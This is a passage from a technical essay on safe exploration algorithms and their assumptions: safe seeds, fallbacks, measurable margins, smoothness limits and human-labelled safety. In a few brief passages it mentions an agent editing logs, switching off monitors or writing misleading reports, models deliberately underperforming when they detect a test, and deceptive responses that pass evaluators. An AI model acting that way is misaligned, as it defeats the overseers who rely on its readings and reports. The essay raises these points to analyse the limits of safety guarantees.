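Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, found a way to reduce this regret. Their agent starts with a safe policy of slack d, although some other policy may have a much larger slack, ρ. It first searches for a policy with at least half of that larger slack, staying within the limit throughout, and then uses it as the new safe start. Over T episodes, its regret is of order √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), compared with √T/d for an agent that keeps the original policy. For example, with d = 0.01, ρ = 0.5 and 10,000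 episodes, these formulas give 400 for the new agent and 10,000 for the other, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Zuo and Stradi also proved that no safe algorithm can improve on the new rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

So a poor safe policy delays this agent, whereas a poor seed can permanently keep SafeOpt from reaching the best setting. The agent avoids this because the coin toss lets it run policies before it knows whether they are safe. "Zero violation" in this work refers to the expected cost. In the first row of the table, one episode in 16 runs a policy that might cost 100, ten times the limit, and the guarantee still holds because the average is 10. That may be acceptable for a limit on energy use or advertising spending, but not for a limit on fatal crashes.

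The calculation also needs a finite worst case, because the chance of running the new policy shrinks towards zero as w grows. Liaw and Plaut point out that such work generally depends on both bounded violations and a known amount of slack, though their own model requires neither.

### Learning when to abstain

Liaw and Plaut's agent, from the previous section, either commits to a policy it has already learned or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0 and gives it no information about committing. Each situation is a point in n-dimensional space, with the most familiar one at the origin, so distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar a situation is. Committing can lose any amount, but the reward can fall no faster with distance than the slope limit L.

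Their first impossibility theorem concerns an agent that commits in the first round whatever the situation, as many standard algorithms do when they try every option once. If the average distance of situations from the origin is infinite, some reward function gives this agent infinite expected regret.

The expected loss can be infinite even when most situations are close. Suppose the chance that a situation lies at distance r or more is 1/r, for every r above 1, and that committing earns 1 minus L times the distance. Half of all situations are then closer than 2, and only one in 1,000 is farther than 1,000. Each time the distance doubles, the probability halves but the loss roughly doubles, so each doubling adds about 0.7L to the expected loss. Since the distance can double without end, the expected loss is infinite. The proof also works for an agent that commits with some fixed probability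 in the first round, so choosing at random, as in constrained reinforcement learning, would not help. Nor would abstaining for a fixed number of rounds before the first reckless attempt.

Their algorithm therefore takes distance into account. For a run of T rounds, it defines a trusted region of all situations within about ln T of the origin, and it always abstains outside this region. It divides the region into cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)) and tracks the average reward from committing in each cube. Once a cube's average is too low for measurement noise or variation within the cube to explain, the algorithm abstains there permanently. Until then, it commits and updates the average. In one dimension, a run of 10,000 rounds gives a trusted region with a radius of 9.2, split into about 400 intervals.

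SafeOpt tries a point only when it has evidence that the point is safe, whereas this agent, inside its trusted region, keeps committing until it has evidence of harm. It will make some harmful choices, and the slope limit only ensures that the loss from each is no more than about L·ln T. The region grows with T because a longer run gives the agent more time to make up for its losses. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that, as a result, no error in their model is irreparable for every T. This makes sense when the losses are money, but a death in the first round is just as serious however many rounds remain.

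The main positive result is that the agent's expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ² measures the noise and P is the probability that a situation lies outside the radius. The first term is the cost of learning inside the trusted region, and the second is the reward that the agent misses by abstaining outside it. If the situations come independently from any fixed distribution, both terms grow more slowly than T, so the average regret per round shrinks to zero. But it may shrink slowly. With the 1/r distribution above, the agent abstains because of distance in about 11 percent of rounds in a run of 10,000, and still in about 7 percent in a run of a million. It must also know L, the noise level and the length of the run beforehand.

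The second impossibility theorem covers the case from the previous section in which every situation lies at distance T. Regret can then grow in proportion to T whatever the agent does. The upper bound is consistent with this result, because every situation is outside the trusted region and the second term equals T. The agent can stay safe by abstaining, but there is no situation in which it can learn safely.

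### Is doing nothing safe?

All of this requires abstaining to be harmless in every situation. Stradi and colleagues say that real applications commonly offer a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. This is plausible before a task begins, when a car can stay parked, a surgeon can decline to operate, and an engineer can leave a database as it is.

It is much less plausible that doing nothing is safe halfway through a task. If the program driving a car at 110 kilometres per hour stops sending commands, the car will leave its lane at the next bend. If the program instead brakes to a halt in the fast lane, the cars behind may crash into it. A surgeon who has clamped an artery can't just step back, because the tissue beyond the clamp may be losing its blood supply. If a software agent stops after moving 60 percent of a shop's customer records to a new database, programs that read only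 one of the two databases may miss some customers, and every new order can add to the confusion.

In each case, stopping is dangerous because of what the agent has already done. Liaw and Plaut's model can't represent this, because each situation in it is independent of the agent's earlier actions. If abstaining could also cause unlimited losses, the model would no longer solve the "Heaven or Hell" problem, because the agent could again face two options without knowing which leads to disaster.

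A safe policy is better than a safe default action in this respect, because it specifies what to do at every step. The surgeon's safe policy might be a conservative operation that she knows how to finish. But a policy that is safe from the start of an episode may not be safe for an agent that switches to it partway through. The algorithm of Stradi and colleagues avoids this problem because it tosses its coin before the episode and then follows the chosen policy to the end.

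### Building in a fallback

Designers can respond that they can build a safe way out where none exists naturally. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) do this in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* with an algorithm called SOOPER. They criticize an earlier method for assuming an emergency stop that can in effect "stop time" in any state. SOOPER can instead switch during an episode to a cautious policy that designers prepare from existing data or in a simulator.

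Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the action; otherwise, the cautious policy chooses one. For example, suppose the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 3, ignoring the lower weight that the method gives to later costs. If the estimate is 5, the total is 8 and the agent takes the action, but if the estimate is 8, the total is 11 and the cautious policy chooses instead. Because the check comes before the action, the cautious policy takes over while it can still keep the total within the budget.

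The agent also practises in a learned simulation, where an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. This teaches it to look for better routes that don't need that policy. Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. On standard benchmarks, SOOPER was substantially safer than the methods they compared it with, and it performed better. They also tested it on real hardware.

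The guarantee holds only if the cautious policy stays within the budget under every model of the system that the designers consider plausible at the start, so they need good data or a good simulator before the agent's first real action. The proof also assumes known limits on how sharply costs and the system's behaviour can change. And the agent has to give up any action from which the fallback might not recover, even if the action would probably have worked.

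Fallbacks also take engineering work and spare capacity. A car that can pull over by itself needs a controller for the maneuver, enough distance from other traffic and somewhere to stop. An operating team may need a second surgeon and a supply of blood. A safer database migration keeps the old database up to date until the new one has passed its checks, which means storing the data twice and making every change in both places. Each of these measures is specific to one task, and its designers have to know what can go wrong in that task. A sandbox can serve as a common starting point for some software tasks. For other tasks, a general learning agent would need a suitable fallback for every kind it might begin, and its designers would have to provide many of these fallbacks before knowing what the tasks are.

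## A safety measure that is known and can be observed

SOOPER hands control to its cautious policy when carrying on might exceed the cost budget. It can do this only because its designers have defined a cost and the agent can measure it. SafeOpt relies on a similar premise, a known safety function that it observes in every trial. This premise combines four demands:

1. Someone has named the quantity that matters for safety.
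2. The threshold is in the right place.
3. Every trial returns a reading of the quantity.
4. The reading is a margin: it shows how far the trial was from the threshold, not only on which side it fell.

The drone's rotation speed meets these requirements fairly well. Berkenkamp and colleagues calculated a margin for each flight by subtracting the drone's highest rotation speed from their limit of 0.5 radians per second.

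Choosing the limit still took judgement, because the algorithm takes it as given. The drone could hardly make its one-metre step while rotating more slowly than 0.4 radians per second, so even a gentle flight came within about 0.1 of the limit. A limit of 0.4 would have left almost no room to explore, and a much higher one might have allowed the settings that caused the crash. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical test for certifying AI systems, calls the choice of an acceptable failure rate a normative decision. It follows the example of aviation, where experts deliberated for decades to set a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A general learning agent would need such a limit for every kind of harm its tasks could cause.

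### Why the reading has to be a margin

On the dial, the first margin reading certified every setting up to 0.4. Suppose the machine instead has only a warning light, which is always green when the true margin is zero or more and always red otherwise. A green light at 0 shows only that the margin there is at least zero. The margin at 0.01 could still be −0.01, so the green light certifies only the setting 0.

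A margin also makes danger visible before the algorithm reaches it. As the algorithm approached the dangerous settings between 1.2 and 1.5, its readings dropped from 0.7 to 0.2, and it stopped at 1.1. The light would have stayed green up to 1.2 and turned red only once the machine was running at a dangerous setting.

When trials only pass or fail, an engineer can still bound the failure rate by counting clean trials. If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. After n clean trials, she can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of this rule when some were reporting no deaths from endoscopic operations. After 60 operations without a death,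 a surgeon can say with 95 percent confidence only that the death rate is below about 5 percent.

The number of trials needed rises quickly for rarer failures. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, calculates that 29 trials without a failure are enough to show a failure rate of at most 1 in 10, but that showing a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

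Counting failures does not make exploration safe, because the failures happen during the trials. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, 30,000 trials would contain about 30 failures. The result also applies only to the system and conditions tested. An engineer can use a margin reading at one setting to learn about nearby settings, but can't do the same with 30,000 failure-free runs without also assuming a limit on how fast the failure rate can change.

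Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a test that finds no harmful answers should change beliefs about a language model. The calculation compares the hypothesis that the model gives harmful answers at a certain rate with the hypothesis that it does so half as often. The test has 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, a clean result cuts the odds in its favour by a factor of about 14. If the higher rate is 1 in 10,000, the odds fall by less than 3 percent. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

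Developers can sometimes replace pass-or-fail results with a graded measure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each query would produce a particular harmful output, such as instructions for making chlorine gas. A query that does so once in 1,000 attempts and one that does so once in a billion will both almost always pass a single test, but the first is much more worrying. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small set of queries and extended it to predict the highest score in a much larger set. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

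The forecast is useful for planning but weaker than a certificate. In the tests of the single riskiest query, it was too low 34 percent of the time. The method also assumes that test queries resemble those in real use, and it requires someone to specify the harmful behaviour first. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) used a different method to estimate the probability of rare behaviours and found that its estimates varied substantially with the assumed mix of prompts.

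### Several constraints, and one left out

Most machines can fail in more than one way. SafeOpt-MC, the extension by Berkenkamp and colleagues, allows any number of safety functions, g₁ to g_q, each of which must stay at or above zero. Every trial returns a reading of the performance and of all q safety functions. A new setting a′ enters the safe set only if, for every i from 1 to q, some setting a already in the set satisfies

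lᵢ(a) − L·d(a, a′) ≥ 0,

where lᵢ(a) is the lower confidence bound of gᵢ at a. Different settings can supply the evidence for different constraints. The next trial takes place at the candidate where any one of the functions, including performance, is most uncertain. Under the same kinds of assumptions as Theorem 1, all q safety functions stay at or above zero in every trial, with probability at least 1 − δ.

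The guarantee covers only g₁ to g_q. Suppose the margin on the dial measures vibration, and the machine also has a temperature margin with the same error and slope limits. At setting 0, the vibration margin reads 0.5 and the temperature margin reads 0.3. If the engineer has listed both, the vibration margin allows settings up to 0.4 but the temperature margin only up to 0.2, so the safe set ends at 0.2.

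If she has listed only vibration, the algorithm runs its next trial at 0.4. By then the temperature margin may have fallen from 0.3 to −0.1, in which case the machine overheats. The vibration reading is 0.7, well within the safe range, and the theorem's conclusion is still true because it concerns only vibration. A better vibration sensor or a smaller δ would not have prevented the overheating.

The engineer can add temperature to the list after the first machine burns out, much as the drone team added rotation speed. This is reasonable if losing a machine is acceptable. She could also list more constraints from the start, but only for dangers she has thought of. Each constraint needs its own sensor and threshold, and the seed has to satisfy all of them with some slack.

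### Harms that the reading misses

Even a quantity on the list can give a misleading reading, partly because harm may come after the reading. *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour, one metre from a brick wall. Even a Formula 1 driver could not prevent the crash, but a sensor that checks only whether the car has hit anything would show no problem for another 36 milliseconds.

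Their algorithm therefore requires the current action to be safe and, with high probability, every later action in the episode to be safe too. To check this, it makes a pessimistic estimate of how far the agent's situation could change. The estimate relies on a known conservative policy, such as driving at a low constant speed, that keeps each change small.

This deals with delays inside an episode, but some harm appears only after the episode ends. If a drug's side effect takes a month to appear, a patient on daily doses will have taken about 30 of them before the first useful reading. An algorithm that treats the early readings as complete may certify higher doses in the meantime. It could wait a month after each change, but someone would have to know that a month is long enough.

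Harm may also go unreported. In *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) presented StageOpt, which first expands the safe set and then looks for the best choice inside it. They used it over ten weeks and 564 trials to tune spinal cord stimulation for a patient with tetraplegia, and report that it tried no unsafe stimulation patterns. StageOpt needed only comparisons between patterns to find the most effective one, but it still needed readings of safety, and they suggest asking patients how comfortable the stimulation is. But a spinal injury can dull sensation, so a patient may not feel that a pattern is harming her, and a patient who does feel it may not want to complain.

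If 300 people use a service and none complains, the counting rule implies that the complaint rate is probably below 1 percent. But if only one in ten of those harmed would complain, the rate of harm could be as high as 10 percent. If nobody knows what share would complain, the absence of complaints sets no limit on the rate of harm. People who never used the service can also be harmed, for example when an agent publishes their private details, and they may not know whom to complain to.

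A third problem is that the reading may be of a proxy that stops tracking the real aim. This happened with the drone that crashed, whose score counted only position error. Near the starting settings, where the engineers had experience, flights with small position errors were also stable, but this was no longer true at the very aggressive settings the search tried later. Kaur cites a rule from medicine that a proxy supports claims about an outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the target population. An exploring agent keeps moving into situations where nobody has checked whether the proxy still predicts the outcome.

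For the worst harms, the relevant quantity is a probability, which a single trial cannot reveal. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) define safety in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and point out that an agent can observe only whether a catastrophe occurred. A round without a catastrophe gives a reading of 1 whether that chance was 0.9999 or 0.2. The largest possible error is therefore close to 1, so LoSBO's rule, which subtracts this error from the reading, could not certify anything as safe.

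Small differences in the probability of avoiding catastrophe in each round matter a great deal over time. An agent with a probability of 0.9999 has a 90 percent chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without a catastrophe, but only a 37 percent chance of getting through 10,000. Close calls can sometimes provide a measure of safety. For example, the distance between two aircraft shows how near they came to colliding. But many catastrophes have no such measure, and the agent that Plaut, Zhu and Russell propose uses no safety measurements and learns from a mentor instead.

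Finally, an agent may change the reading. SafeOpt only chooses settings and has no access to the sensor, but an agent working on a computer may be able to edit a log, switch off a monitor or write a misleading report. An unsafe trial can then lead LoSBO to certify other settings, which normally cannot happen. For example, if a setting has a true margin of −0.2 but also raises the sensor's output by 0.7, the reading is 0.5, and LoSBO certifies every setting within 0.4 of it even though the trial was unsafe. Any action that happens to raise the reading will look safer than it is, even if the agent has no intention to deceive.

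More tests may not solve this problem. Kaur notes that AI models can deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation. If a model follows one strategy whenever it recognizes a test, its results all depend on that strategy, so they are no longer independent evidence. Even 30,000 clean trials may then show little more than that the model can recognize the test.

### Learning safety from human judgements

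People can often recognize harm that they cannot define or measure. The owner of a cleaning robot can look at a picture taken at the top of the stairs and say that rolling forward would be unsafe. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) uses such judgements in an algorithm called SABRE. Between episodes, SABRE asks a person to label actions as safe or unsafe in situations the robot has already met, including actions it has never tried.

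SABRE starts with a collection of possible safety rules and discards those that conflict with a person's safety labels. The robot follows a new policy only if every remaining rule classes all its actions as safe. Within these limits, it seeks out situations where the rules disagree, because labels are most useful there. The robot never takes an unsafe action during training if the true rule is in the collection, the labels are correct, and the robot starts with a known safe policy, such as staying still. SABRE doesn't need thousands of clean trials because the person labels actions before the robot takes them, but this requires the person to foresee the harm.

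*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a standard way of training language models, in which people judge a model's responses and an algorithm adjusts the model to get better judgements. Existing methods can produce a safe model at the end but may produce unsafe ones during training. Chen and colleagues require every version of the model that the algorithm runs during training to satisfy every harmlessness constraint. This includes slightly altered versions that the algorithm runs only to find out which changes help.

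Several evaluators say whether each response satisfies a constraint, and the method estimates the response's margin from their yes-or-no answers. It assumes that the chance of a "yes" depends on the hidden margin m through a known formula, called a link function. A common choice is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which gives an estimated margin of 0 for 50 "yes" answers out of 100, 0.2 for 55, and 1 for 73. The algorithm averages these estimates over many responses and subtracts an allowance for error to get a cautious margin for the policy.

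The algorithm then maximizes helpfulness plus a small multiple of the logarithm of each margin. As a margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, which pushes the policy away from the threshold. The algorithm also limits the size of each update so that no margin shrinks by more than half.

The proof assumes a known starting policy that meets every threshold with some slack, a known link function, and known limits on how sharply the policy's behaviour changes with its parameters. It also assumes that whenever some margins are thin, a single change of parameters can increase all of the thin ones. Given enough judgements, with high probability every policy during training keeps all its margins above a positive minimum, and the final policy is close to the best one allowed.

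These constraints apply to the average over a policy's responses, so a policy that satisfies them can still occasionally produce a very harmful response. Adding constraints also makes the guaranteed minimum much smaller. Even in the most favourable case, one constant in its formula drops from about 0.08 with a single constraint to below 0.00001 with three. Smaller margins require more accurate estimates, and therefore more judgements.

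| Demand | What the method requires |
|---|---|
| A named quantity | Partly relaxed: nobody has to write a formula for harm, but someone must list the constraints, such as limits on toxicity or deception, and ask evaluators about each. |
| A correct threshold | Kept: evaluators judge responses against a fixed threshold for each constraint. |
| A reading from every trial | Kept: evaluators must judge responses from every policy that the algorithm runs, and must be able to notice the harm. |
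| A margin | Relaxed: yes-or-no answers are enough, if the link function is correct. |

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with only eight trainable parameters. In three runs of 300 updates, the estimated safety margin stayed positive throughout, and the helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74. A competing method that guarantees safety only on average reached 2.94, but 43.5 percent of its policies during training had negative estimated margins.

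The evaluators in these tests were simulated. Each update used more than 260,000 yes-or-no judgements of harmlessness, or about 79 million over a run, far too many to collect from people. The simulated evaluators also answered according to the kind of link function that the proof assumes, so the experiments don't show whether real people would answer this way. If a deceptive response looks harmless to 73 people out of 100, the formula gives it a margin of 1 no matter how harmful it is, and asking 10,000 people would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

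## Smoothness that carries safety from one trial to the next

Even a perfect measurement describes only the setting that the algorithm has just tried. SafeOpt can certify a neighbouring setting as safe before trying it only because it assumes that the safety function is smooth and that the user knows how smooth. The original algorithm needs the user to specify this smoothness with both a Lipschitz constant and a bound on the function's RKHS norm.

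Engineers would recognize the Lipschitz constant L as a sensitivity, and *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* suggests deriving it from physics or from a detailed simulation. For example, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs v²/12 metres to stop from speed v. At speeds up to 30 metres per second, each extra metre per second adds at most 5 metres to the stopping distance, so L is 5.

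The RKHS norm is harder to picture. It applies to functions built by adding up copies of the kernel, each centred on some point xᵢ and multiplied by a weight αᵢ. The squared norm is the sum of αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of centres. A function that swings sharply needs large positive and negative weights close together, which makes its norm large. If k(x, x) = 1, a function with norm B can change between x and x′ by at most

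B·√(2 − 2k(x, x′)).

With the kernel used earlier for the dial, exp(−d²/1.28), a function that drops from 1 to −1 must have a norm of at least 2.3 if the drop happens over a distance of 0.8, and at least 8.1 if it happens over 0.2. With a narrower kernel, exp(−d²/0.08), the drop over 0.2 is possible with a norm of only 2.3. Because the norm depends on the engineer's choice of kernel as well as on the machine, she can't measure it as she could a temperature.

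Assuming that f has a finite norm is fairly harmless, since with many common kernels such functions can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. But SafeOpt needs a specific upper bound, B, on that norm. In modern versions of the theory, a valid confidence interval extends B standard deviations on each side of the estimate, plus a further amount for noise. If the true norm is 10, the interval must extend more than ten standard deviations on each side, while most users choose two or three. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* reviews the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and finds none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a usable bound.

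### What a wrong limit does

On the dial, with an assumed limit of 1 per unit, the first reading certified every setting up to 0.4. If the margin can actually change by 3 per unit, it could fall from 0.4 at the seed to zero at a setting of 0.13 and to −0.8 at a setting of 0.4. Because SafeOpt relies on the wrong limit, it runs its second trial at 0.4, the certified setting where the margin could be lowest.

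The readings may not reveal the mistake in time. Suppose the second trial goes well and returns 0.7, as it did before. Readings of 0.5 and 0.7 at a distance of 0.4 suggest a slope of about 0.5, well within the assumed limit, so the algorithm certifies settings up to 1.0 and tries 1.0 next. But the margin could stay at 0.6 up to a setting of 0.7 and then fall by 3 per unit, reaching zero at 0.9 and −0.3 at 1.0. The third trial would then be unsafe, even though both earlier readings fit a limit of 1.

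If the engineer had set L to 3, every trial would have been safe, but the first step would have been only a third as long. If she had set it to 30 as a precaution, she could have certified settings only up to 0.013 from the first reading, and on a grid coarser than that, the search would never have left the seed.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* also tested wrong norm bounds in its simulations comparing SafeOpt with LoSBO. All 100 artificial functions had a norm of exactly 10, so the researchers knew the correct bound. For each function, they set the safety threshold a little below the average value and gave SafeOpt a slope limit 10 percent above the steepest measured slope.

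On the worst of the 100 functions, the usual width of two standard deviations led to an unsafe trial in 2,862 of the 10,000 runs. The theoretical width with a norm bound of 2.5, instead of the correct 10, led to 1,338 unsafe runs, although the researchers had set the acceptable probability of failure at 1 percent. With the correct bound, no run was unsafe.

| Interval width | Unsafe runs, worst function | Unsafe runs, average of all functions | Runs that never started exploring |
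|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 28.6% | 4.0% | 1.9% |
| Theory, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 13.4% | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| Theory, norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.4% |
| Theory, norm bound 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.3% |

The average failure rates are much lower than the worst case, and with the bound of 2.5 the average is below 1 percent. But an engineer has one machine and can't tell beforehand whether it resembles the average function or the one that failed in more than an eighth of runs. The correct slope limit did not prevent these failures, because SafeOpt subtracts the allowance for distance from a lower bound that was already too high.

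A user can't simply pick a very large norm bound. In the last row, doubling the correct value more than doubled the share of runs that never left the starting points. A user also can't judge whether a bound of 20 is cautious or reckless for her machine.

### Measuring the limit takes trials

An engineer who doesn't know the limit can't guarantee that measuring it is safe, because each measurement is a trial on the machine and she needs the limit to certify the trial. Global optimization and control engineering have established methods for estimating a Lipschitz constant from data, but *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* rejects them for this reason when safety is a hard requirement.

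Estimates of L and the norm from safe trials also tend to be too low. The steepest slope between two accurate readings is only a lower bound on L, because the function may be steeper where nobody has measured. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) found in *PACSBO* that the norm of the fitted function approaches the true norm from below as data accumulate. An algorithm that used the fitted norm as its bound would therefore be too optimistic, especially at the start.

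Many systems also change fastest where they become dangerous, and a safe algorithm avoids those places. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose distance from its resting point is multiplied by a number a at every step. The system settles when a = 0.9999 but moves ever further away when a = 1.0001. After 1,000 steps, the two distances are still similar, at 0.90 and 1.11 times the starting distance. After 100,000 steps, the first has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000 and the second has grown by about the same factor. A limit on how fast the system's behavior changes, if estimated from short trials, may therefore be far too low for long ones.

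A simulator can avoid this circularity, because a crash in simulation harms nobody, but the limit is then only as accurate as the simulator. Stenger and colleagues note that finding an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant "is not trivial" in practice.

### Learning the limit during the search

Many recent methods still take the norm bound as given. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) allows any measurement noise the user can simulate, but assumes she knows the norm. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a known norm bound for the unknown behaviour of a whole system. Researchers are still working on how to estimate the norm, for example in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026).

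Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues replace the guess with an estimate recalculated in every round. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that match the readings so far, allowing for noise, and vary freely everywhere else. It calculates each function's norm, discards some of the highest (nearly 80 at most, with their settings) and uses the highest remaining norm as the bound. As an extra precaution, a neural network trained on artificial functions sets a minimum for the bound. The algorithm also estimates separate norms for small regions around past trials. These are often lower than the norm for the whole range, because the steepest parts of the function tend to lie in unsafe regions that the algorithm never enters.

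In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimated bound was too low in only two cases. In another test, where the true norm was 5, SafeOpt ran unsafe trials with a bound of 1 and failed to find the optimum in time with a bound of 25. The new algorithm found the optimum safely. It also tuned a real Furuta pendulum in 30 trials, all safe.

The proof assumes that the norm of the true function and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this implies a "sampling oracle", meaning that the user could draw functions from the distribution that produced the true one. If the true function drops sharply in a way that the random functions rarely do, the norm estimate may be too low. The guarantee is also modest. With the settings in their experiments and 99 percent confidence in the norm estimate, the probability of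 an entirely safe run is guaranteed to be at least 89 percent.

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* uses neither the norm nor the slope limit. The user describes the unknown function as a sum of fixed building blocks with random weights. The algorithm draws many such functions and adjusts each one to fit the readings. The lowest and highest values of these functions at each setting become the bounds. In an example with 1,000 settings, the basic theory required 21,338 random functions for bounds that contain the true function with 90 percent probability. A refinement that counts how many functions touch the bounds needed only 674 in its final batch.

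The building blocks may include sudden jumps, which neither a finite slope limit nor the usual kernels allow. But the user must expect the jumps and include them in the model, because the proof assumes that the true function is drawn from that model. The paper leaves the effects of a wrong model to future work. The guarantee covers each trial separately. If each trial independently had exactly a 90 percent chance of being safe, a run of 20 trials would be entirely safe only 12 percent of the time. The bounds were more cautious than that in practice, and the algorithm tuned a real pendulum in 20 trials without breaking the angle limits.

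A third approach, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, corrects the interval width whenever the algorithm makes too many mistakes. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, describe how it works. The algorithm keeps a running score, Δ, which it updates after each trial:

Δ_new = Δ_old + η(err − α)

Here err is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, α is the allowed rate of unsafe trials, and η sets how quickly the score adjusts. With α at 1 percent, 99 safe trials cancel the effect of one unsafe trial. A higher score widens the intervals. At a score of 0.95, they extend 1.96 standard deviations on each side. As the score approaches 1, their width grows without limit, leaving only choices already known to be safe.

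This method needs no limit on smoothness, and it keeps the share of unsafe trials over the whole run at or below a rate that the user chooses. But it sets the width of its confidence intervals from the harm it causes. At a rate of 1 percent, a clinical study with 1,000 patients could give up to ten of them an unsafe treatment. The method also needs a safe seed, and someone has to notice the violations.

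Avery and colleagues extend the method to harm that nobody can observe directly. For example, a doctor may require a new drug to work nearly as well as the standard drug would have for the same patient, but the patient never took the standard drug. Their algorithm predicts the missing outcome from earlier patients and adds a safety margin based on how far off such predictions have been. This works only if the earlier patients resemble the new ones or the doctor knows how to reweight their data.

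| Method | What the user no longer has to know | What the method still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Norm estimated from data (Tokmak and colleagues) | The norm bound | A safe seed, a suitable kernel, and random functions whose norms are distributed like the true one |
| Function-based uncertainty (*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*) | The norm bound and the slope limit | A safe seed, and a true function drawn from the user's model |
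| Width corrected from violations (Avery and colleagues) | The correct interval width | A safe seed, violations that someone can detect or estimate, and a tolerable rate of harm |

### Do similar actions have similar consequences?

Controller settings have a natural measure of distance, so a gain of 0.41 is close to a gain of 0.40. A general learning agent chooses between commands, messages and purchases, and it is less clear which of these are close. Its actions also build on one another. If each step of a task can double a small difference, ten steps can multiply it by 1,024. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that proofs relying on Lipschitz limits for a system's step-by-step behaviour can require an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

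Plaut and colleagues proposed a form of smoothness for agents that can ask a mentor what to do. They call it local generalization:

|μ_t(s, π(s)) − μ_t(s, π(s′))| ≤ L·‖s − s′‖

Here s is the agent's current situation and s′ is another, such as one in which it has already asked the mentor. The mentor would take action π(s) in the first and π(s′) in the second. The function μ_t(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t if the agent takes action a in situation s. The left side is therefore how much the chance of avoiding catastrophe in s differs between π(s) and π(s′). If L is 0.5 and the situations are 0.02 apart, reusing the mentor's action from s′ lowers that chance by at most one percentage point.

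Local generalization compares two actions in the same situation, so it allows one situation to be much more dangerous than another. For example, it allows driving on a wet road to be riskier than driving on a dry one, as long as following the mentor's dry-road advice on the wet road is nearly as safe as following the mentor's wet-road advice. If the mentor always takes the best action, ordinary Lipschitz continuity implies local generalization.

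Plaut and colleagues argue that people also transfer knowledge between similar situations, and that this ability seems fundamental to intelligence. In a later paper, they consider a doctor who looks at spots on X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry a similar risk of cancer if they have the same density and location. But if the risk jumps for any spot larger than 3 mm, local generalization may fail for an encoding (a numerical description of the situation) that records size as a single dimension.

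They reply that a better encoding would not represent these two spots as similar. Suppose the wrong advice just above 3 mm lowers safety by 20 percentage points. If the encoding records only size, spots on either side of 3 mm can be arbitrarily close together, so no finite L is large enough. If it also includes a number that is 0 up to 3 mm and 1 above it, the two spots are always at least 1 apart, and an L of 0.2 is large enough.

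This reply makes the assumption much easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy. No two actions can differ in safety by more than 1, so an encoding that puts every pair of situations at least 1/L apart satisfies local generalization automatically. But that encoding is useless, because every new situation looks unfamiliar and the agent has to ask every time. A useful encoding has to group situations where the same advice is safe and separate them from those where it isn't.

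Plaut and colleagues require the agent only to measure how far the current situation is from the nearest one in which the mentor recommended the action it is considering. The agent does not need to know the encoding or L. They concede that measuring this distance is "far from trivial" but consider it more tractable than constructing the whole encoding. However, the distances must come from an encoding in which local generalization holds. In the X-ray example, an agent that has asked only about 3 mm must treat 3.1 mm as unfamiliar, so its measure of distance must already reflect the danger above the line.

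### A changed character and a changed detail

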